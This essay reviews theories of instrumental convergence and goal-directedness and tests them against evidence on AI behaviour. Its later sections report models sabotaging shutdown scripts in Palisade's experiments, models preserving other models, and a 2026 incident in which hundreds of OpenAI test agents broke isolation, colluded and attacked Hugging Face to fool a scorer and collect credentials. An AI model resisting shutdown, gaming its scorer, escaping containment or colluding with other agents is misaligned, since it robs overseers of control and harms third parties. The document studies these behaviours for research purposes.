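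Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis is that some aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an AI that wanted to count the grains of sand on a beach and one that wanted to calculate digits of pi would both have a reason to keep running. Both would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing their goals, because with different goals they would abandon the work.

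Bostrom introduces these aims as ones that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue, but in his formal statement he writes only "many". He also lists cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for instance to convince others that it will keep its promises. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have good reasons to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

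An agent may also have a reason to do something and still not do it. Money helps with most goals, yet few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and there are easier ways to get money. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly objects to arguments for catastrophe that, even if some power is useful for nearly any goal, it doesn't follow that an AI would go as far as disempowering humanity to get it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* argues that the thesis is only as strong as our grounds for expecting certain goals and a certain degree of rationality. It also reviews Eric Drexler's proposal that very capable AI may take the form of many narrow services, in which case there might be no single agent with long-term goals for the thesis to describe.

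### A robot, a corridor and three rooms

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea into theorems. In its models, an agent moves between states, each of which has a reward, and an optimal agent earns as much reward as possible. A state gives the agent more *power* if the agent can earn more reward from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

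Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms. It can't stay in the corridor, but it can settle in any of the rooms. Shutdown and the three rooms each get a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. If the robot maximizes its long-run average reward, the moment in the corridor doesn't matter, and it should choose whichever of the four has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, so staying on is best three times in four.

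The corridor also gives the robot more power. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown gives an average reward of 0.5, while the best of three rooms gives an average of 0.75.

The theorems don't depend on drawing rewards at random. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards to the four final states, and only six put the highest reward on shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. Under the game's rules but with different scoring, most reward functions still favour avoiding the ghosts, because death leads to a single "game over" screen and survival leads to thousands of other states.

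"Most" counts the possible assignments without considering how likely anyone is to choose them. Turner and colleagues say so in a footnote, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The step that fails for trained systems is therefore the one from "most reward functions" to "the goal that training will probably produce". Changing how the robot gets its rewards changes the answer a great deal:

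| How the final states get their rewards | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| Independent draws from one distribution | 25% |
| One draw for shutdown and one that all three rooms share | 50% |
| Shutdown always gets 0.9, and each room gets a random reward between 0 and 1 | 73% |
| Independent draws, with the rooms divided into 300 separate places | 0.3% |

A robot that doesn't care which room it is in has only two outcomes to compare, so its chance is 50%. The 73% is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, the chance that no room beats a shutdown reward that developers have deliberately set high. The last row describes the same robot and building, and its result differs only because the modeller counted more places. Dancoff and Quastler's estimates of the information in a human body were hard to use because of the same weakness. Patience also matters, since a robot that cares only about the next step compares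 shutdown with the corridor and prefers shutdown half the time.

Shutdown isn't special in the theorem, either. In the first row, each room is also best only one time in four, so the robot tends not to end up in any particular room. Shutdown differs from the rooms in that the robot can't leave it to go somewhere better.

Two further gaps separate the theorem from trained systems. First, trained systems are rarely optimal, though Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Second, developers use reward to change a network, and the network need not come to pursue that reward, as Turner also argued in 2022.

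Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offered a partial answer in 2023. They assumed that a trained agent has learned one of the many goals consistent with its training rewards. Those rewards don't determine what the agent will do if it faces a choice about shutdown unlike anything in training. Krakovna and Kramár proved, under simplifying assumptions, that it will probably avoid shutdown in that situation. This is a better model of training than a random draw, but it still requires an assumption about how likely each of the remaining goals is. Training that covers many kinds of shutdown would also leave fewer possible goals.

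In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted the assumption that an agent's desires are drawn at random and used decision theory to study how such agents would choose. He found that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe weakly at best. Money and survival often do give an agent more choices later, as a defender could reply, but someone has to show that this holds in the situation in question. Turner and colleagues likewise say that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power would take it from others.

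### Do consistent preferences amount to goals?

Omohundro expected AI systems to become more like the rational agents of economic theory. One reason, used in *coherence arguments*, is that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they prefer. Starting with tea, they pay to exchange it for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and end up with the drink they started with and three pence less.

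In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions chooses as if they were maximizing the average value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. One condition rules out cycles like the one with the drinks. Another requires that, given any two options, the person either prefers one or values both exactly equally. According to the coherence argument, if an agent breaks the conditions, there is another strategy that would never do worse than the agent's and would sometimes do better.

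The argument is weaker for the condition about ranking. Someone may be unable to choose between a week in Rome and a week in the Alps, and still be unable to choose when the hotel in Rome adds a free breakfast. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that such a person can avoid sure losses by never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. Avoiding sure losses therefore doesn't require a complete ranking, or the utility function that depends on one.

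The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes a more basic objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, which is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to that exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. Even the tea drinker might have wanted that sequence of drinks at that price. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point. Coherence by itself therefore can't show that AI systems will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

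Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) argues, in reply to Shah, that coherence arguments still describe a pressure toward such behavior. An agent that already wants things, but inconsistently, loses some of what it wants, so it has a reason to become more consistent. This is plausible for an agent that can change itself, but the argument assumes that the agent starts with something like goals, and it doesn't establish how strong the pressure is.

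Another reply is that a utility function has more content if it must also cover what the robot would have done in other circumstances. Shah grants this but still holds that no conclusion about AI risk follows without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely. He seems right. A utility function, like a generative model in the free-energy principle, becomes informative when researchers estimate it from one task and it correctly predicts choices in another.

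### What counts as optimizing?

In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), the AI researcher Alex Flint defined an optimizing system without referring to preferences. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from any of a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. A house under construction and its builders together form an optimizing system, because the builders will put a wall back up if a storm knocks it down. Since Flint's definition covers the builders and house as a whole, he doesn't have to say where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

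This definition of an optimizing system is close to that of an attractor, and a marble in a bowl of syrup meets it. That makes it easy to apply to a trained system, since a researcher can interfere with a program's work halfway through and see whether it recovers. But because the marble also qualifies, a system can meet the definition without seeking survival or resources. The alarming systems are those that reach their target from a very wide range of starting points and despite a very wide range of disturbances, and the definition does not identify which systems those are.

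Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimization in 2008. It applies the formula for functional information to the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one a system achieved, so the result also depends on what someone counts as a possible outcome.

### Do general agents contain world models?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which does well enough at long sequences of goals must contain a model of its environment. The agent contains a model in the sense that one can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

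The proof infers probabilities from the bets an agent chooses. Suppose we want to know how often a door opens when a robot pushes it. We let the robot choose between two goals for 100 pushes: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. If we raise *k* and the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" at 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

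Let *P* be the true probability, $\hat P$ the one recovered from the agent's choices, *n* the number of goals the agent can pursue in sequence, and *δ* the share of the best possible success rate that it may lose. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *n* is 101, *δ* is 0.1 and the true probability is 50%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. If the true probability is 1%, the error can be 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events, including rare disasters.

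This theorem is much more informative than Conant and Ashby's, under which a regulator that always does the same thing counts as a model. But it has a limit, since Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is competent. The goals in the proof come close to testing directly whether the agent has the right probabilities, so it isn't very surprising that an agent which always chooses well has them. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. It also requires a finite list of states that the agent can fully observe, probabilities that stay constant, and a route from every state to every other. The last requirement excludes permanent shutdown, so this theorem and the shutdown result can't both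 apply to the robot in the corridor. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partly hidden environments and to randomness.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent that broke their assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The agent's environment had 20 states and five actions. They still recovered a fairly accurate model of it, and the average error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer sequences. This is encouraging because real AI systems are uneven in much the same way. But the method needs a list of states, which nobody has for an AI system that browses the internet.

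### Is reasoning like momentum or like fitness?

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, criticized the outlook behind theories of this kind in an essay called *Realism about rationality*. *Something like realism about rationality* describes that outlook as the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity for every object. Biologists can define fitness too, roughly as success in leaving offspring, but what makes an organism fit depends on where it lives and what lives around it, so no formula gives the fitness of a thick coat. If intelligence is like fitness, a theory of perfectly rational agents may be of little use for understanding the systems that companies build.

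The essay set off a long argument about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was then trying to work out the mathematics of reliable agents. Not all supporters of that research accepted that it depended on realism, and the participants never fully agreed on what the dispute was about. One defence compared the search to early astronomy. People who thought that planets move in perfect circles were wrong, but they were nearer the truth than people who thought that planets follow no simple rule. However, we can tell that only in hindsight, and people who looked for simple rules of history were also confident. Population geneticists also have a good deal of mathematics about fitness, which is useful once they have measured fitness in a particular population.

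Ngo has since changed his mind and endorses something close to the view he criticized. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he argues that agents of every size follow the same principles, which he calls "scale-free". Technical researchers on AI could therefore learn from economists and other social scientists, who could learn from them in turn. He has sketched a theory in which an agent is a coalition of smaller, cooperating agents. *Hierarchical Agency* makes a similar proposal and requires the mathematics to treat a group of agents as the same type of object as its members. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement.

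This is close to what James Grier Miller attempted in *Living Systems*. A known obstacle is that a group can lack a property that all its members have. Suppose three friends rank three restaurants. Ann prefers A to B to C, Ben prefers B to C to A, and Cat prefers C to A to B. Each friend is consistent, but by majority vote the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so someone could charge it a penny a swap, like the tea drinker. A theory of agency at every scale has to specify when consistency carries over from the members to the group. Until it does, it makes no prediction that economists or AI researchers could test.

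### Opposite conclusions from general theories

People who want AI to develop faster also appeal to broad theory. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a pseudonymous co-author set out the principles of *effective accelerationism*, drawing on Jeremy England's work on driven matter. They argued that physics favours arrangements that capture and use more energy, such as life and markets, and that advanced AI is the next step. They concluded that people should help it along, in accordance with the "will of the universe".

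England's equation doesn't support the first step, because it doesn't determine which of several possible futures will happen. The last step would fail even if the physics were right. A forest fire releases energy far faster than the forest does, but people don't treat that as a reason to start one. A movement to promote the outcome would also be unnecessary if physics guaranteed it.

People who are more worried draw arguments from complexity science. Some argue that AI safety can't be solved once and for all like a mathematical puzzle, because developers, users, governments and AI systems keep adapting to each other. This is sensible, but it applies equally to road safety and doesn't depend on any law of complex systems. It also doesn't rule out proofs about parts of the problem, just as engineers can prove that a car's cruise control is stable even though nobody can prove that traffic is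 safe.

Didier Sornette, best known for applying the physics of critical points to stock market crashes, makes a more specific argument with Lera and Wu in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026). They trace threats and blackmail by language models to the human writing the models learn from, which is full of people using leverage over others. They rely on a theory that sorts human relationships into four basic types (sharing, hierarchy, equal exchange and market pricing) and treat these as attractors, or patterns that repeated interactions settle into. On their account, blackmail combines the coercion of a hierarchy with the price of a market. They consider constraints essential for reducing such behaviour, but call the idea that constraints could fully eliminate it "largely illusory".

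This explanation competes with instrumental convergence. If an AI threatens people because threats serve its goals, then a capable agent that had never seen human writing should also learn to make them. If the AI only learned the pattern from text, there is no reason to expect that. The claim about constraints is harder to test. Sornette and colleagues say that any suppression is fragile and depends on context, so a model that behaves well in every trial may not have faced enough pressure yet. They would need to specify how much pressure should make a model fail, and how often.

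## Have these theories predicted how AI systems behave?

These theories have had some success, but mostly with results that other explanations also predict. Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, have more consistent preferences when they are larger, and some have interfered with attempts to shut them down, much as Omohundro expected. But models also learn from human writing, receive unclear instructions and repeat what training rewarded, which could explain much of this evidence. The clearest success is a prediction about what small networks represent, which came from a theory of prediction rather than a theory of goals.

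### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

If the coherence arguments apply to AI, more capable systems should have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, ranging from the model receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and made the model choose one.

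If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the tea drinker's, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices go round in a circle. In the largest models, less than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function that gives each outcome an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

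Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0, and each has a *σ*² of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The function predicted larger models' choices more accurately. The value that larger models put on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as it should be for an agent that maximizes expected utility.

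Omohundro had predicted this trend in 2007, long before anyone could test it. But according to the coherence argument, agents become consistent because inconsistency causes them losses, and the experiment gave no evidence that such losses had shaped these models. Anything that ranks outcomes by a single standard avoids cyclic preferences, including a model that has only learned from human writing how good or bad people think each outcome is. Larger models would have learned this better. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences also resemble each other more, and suspect that overlapping training text is the reason.

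Their results on waiting for money fit imitation better than coherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply at first and then levels off. This curve fitted better for larger models. People tend to discount the future in the same way, which makes their plans inconsistent. Suppose someone divides the value of money by 1 + *t* if it arrives in *t* months. They prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, which is worth $750 to them now. But they prefer $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because those are worth $107 and $77. A year later, the $1,000 will be available immediately and they will switch to it. The experiment didn't check whether models actually reverse their choices, but a better hyperbolic fit in larger models is the opposite of what the coherence argument predicts.

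The same study gives mixed support to Bostrom's list of common aims. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their strongly held preferences had been reversed, which fits his claim that agents protect their goals. But they mostly disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not change with size. These findings come from models' answers to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say they don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

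It is also unclear how much the answers depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues questioned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and in the middle of unrelated programming work, and the estimated utilities changed little. But the variations they describe are mild, and the models still had to choose one outcome over the other. If a model always picks the outcome listed first, averaging the results from both orders makes it look indifferent, even though the order decided its answers. In 2025 Ariba Khan and colleagues found that models' answers about cultural values were highly unstable across question formats. So the study's estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life needs checking with a question that lets the model call the lives equal.

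A better test is whether the utilities predict answers to a different kind of question. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utility function is meaningful, but the test still compares one set of statements with another, and an AI agent's actions might not match either.

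### Do models use their abilities to reach a goal?

The theorems about power and world models assume an agent that pursues goals well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far this holds by asking whether models use the abilities they have:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}$$

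One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's abilities should let it reach 17 cm but it builds 16.5 cm, it scores 75%, because it gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over the random average. A less capable model can still score 100% if it builds as high as its abilities should allow.

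To estimate what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For example, a model could measure a block any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. One measurement of an 8 cm block is off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements is off by about 0.2 cm. The researchers then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured equally well during the larger task.

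Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Encouragement in the instructions helped, but not enough to get the models to use their abilities fully.

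This result shows that those models didn't meet one of the theorems' conditions, because they were not tireless agents, but it doesn't show that they lacked goals. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures once may be giving up some accuracy for speed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. Models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait, but every task involved blocks. The models are also old by now, and the agents in the July 2026 incident described below had nearly the opposite fault, as many of them worked for days on impossible tasks.

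Good behaviour is also getting harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a system with unwanted goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals. If so, two systems with very different goals can pass the same test, which is a reason to examine their internal workings.

### Belief states in small networks

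One prediction about the inside of a network has done well. It comes from computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others began developing in the late 1980s. The theory describes what a system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. Adam Shai and colleagues applied it in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and its residual stream is the set of numbers it passes from layer to layer.

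Suppose that a machine has three hidden states and prints one letter at each step. Each state prints its own letter, A, B or C, 80% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time. Between letters, the machine stays in its current state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. Someone who sees only the letters can use Bayes' rule to work out which state probably printed the latest one:

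| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| AA | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| AAB | 58% | 37% | 5% |

After two As, a single B isn't enough to make state B the best guess. Each row adds up to 100%, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used a process of this type, and the points for all its possible sequences form a fractal.

They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then looked for a projection of its internal activity onto a plane where the points fell in the positions the theory predicted. The resulting pattern closely resembled the predicted fractal. This is strong evidence because the mathematics determined an intricate shape that few other theories would suggest.

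However, the network might have represented only the probabilities of the next letter, which in this process form a stretched version of the same fractal. The researchers therefore also used a process that produces two random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first is, so a network that represented only the probabilities of the next digit would not distinguish a first digit of 0 from a first digit of 1. The transformer did distinguish them, although it spread the information over several layers.

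In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, including Shai, found that transformers with a single layer only approximate the ideal beliefs, because they combine evidence from earlier letters in parallel instead of updating one letter at a time. A version of the theory that accounted for this difference predicted the altered pattern. Computational mechanics has therefore held up in a limited field, small networks trained on processes whose hidden states researchers chose. Nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary English. The beliefs are also only about what produced the letters, so finding them doesn't show that a network has goals.

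### Do models resist being shut down?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, tested whether language models resist being switched off, as Omohundro expected his chess robot to do. A model worked through simple problems until a message warned that asking for the next one would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

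*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task. The rate varied greatly between models and depended on the instructions. In an earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade had tried increasingly firm instructions to allow shutdown. The firmest put allowing shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". Firmer wording reduced the resistance but didn't always end it.

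Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more ordinary explanation. The company's researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they made it clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Unclear instructions explain much of the effect, but probably not all of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that when Palisade told models in the user's message to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Palisade also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Developers usually train models to give the system prompt more weight, so unclear wording alone doesn't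 explain this.

Google DeepMind's explanation is also close to instrumental convergence. The chess robot has a reason to resist being turned off even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't finish its task while it is off. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish some sums has the same reason. The experiment therefore gives some support to the narrow claim that a model with an unfinished task may treat shutdown as an obstacle, but much less to the claim that models value survival whatever their instructions are.

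A third possibility is that training rewarded models for getting around obstacles. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the obstacle and the task. A model that has learned to get around obstacles should also bypass ones that don't threaten its survival, such as a locked file. If shutting down would complete the task, a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task should shut down, but one that values its own survival should still resist.

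*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. It argues that most of Palisade's results for models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair for clear requests in a user's message, though real instructions are often unclear.

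Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. One suggested explanation is that the models had learned from human text how people protect each other. Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict this behaviour, since keeping another model running may not help a model with its own task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most dramatic evidence comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on tasks that involved breaking into software, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate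 from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to get the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Most of the attackers seem to have hoped to find information in Hugging Face's systems that would help them fool this scorer.

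METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. An attacker could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
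| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, so the exact numbers may be wrong. But interest in the scorer is so widespread that modest errors would not change the overall finding. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected the agents to be stealing answer keys.

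Does this support convergent goals, or reward-seeking that the agents learned in training? In reinforcement learning, an automatic scorer often decides which behaviour to strengthen, so a model may learn to pursue high scores even when its users want something else. The two explanations overlap, but they differ on some points:

| What the agents did | Convergent goals | Learned reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
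| Tried to fool the scorer | Expected only if passing was the goal | Expected |
| Gathered access and general capabilities | Expected | Expected where these might improve a score |
| Seldom reasoned about hiding from people | Surprising in a far-sighted agent | Expected if only the scorer mattered |
| Risked their own tasks to help others | Surprising if each agent cared about its own task | Surprising if each sought its own score |

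Both explanations probably apply. Reward-seeking accounts for the agents' goal, and instrumental convergence accounts for why they collected access and capabilities on the way to it. That collecting is a success for Omohundro's claim about acquiring resources. But agents in a hacking test have unusually good reasons to look for login details, so the incident is weak evidence about agents doing other tasks.

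Neither theory predicted the sacrifices. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help the other agents. Some thought they could no longer pass, and so had less to lose, but at least one still had a large budget. A defender of convergence could say that the group had become the agent whose goals mattered, but that explains the sacrifices only after the fact unless someone can specify when agents will form such a group. One OpenAI researcher offered a simpler explanation, that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

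The 700 attackers also amount to far fewer than 700 independent confirmations, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model and they read each other's messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the message board. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. This suggests that contact with the group, which theories about single agents leave out, mattered a great deal.

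Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but this is hard to assess because there is no agreed scale for measuring how close an incident comes to one. She also forecasts, more usefully, that by about the end of February 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation of their own running inside an AI company. This forecast is only about ability, so agents may not try it even if she is right.

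METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. In July, before its report, METR had called for inquiries into whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforce such misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A controlled comparison would also help, in which researchers gave copies of the same model the same tasks with and without a score, and made some tasks possible and others impossible. If the agents gathered just as much access without a score, reward-seeking would explain less of the behaviour. For now, nobody can run this comparison on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and doesn't let even its own researchers use it.
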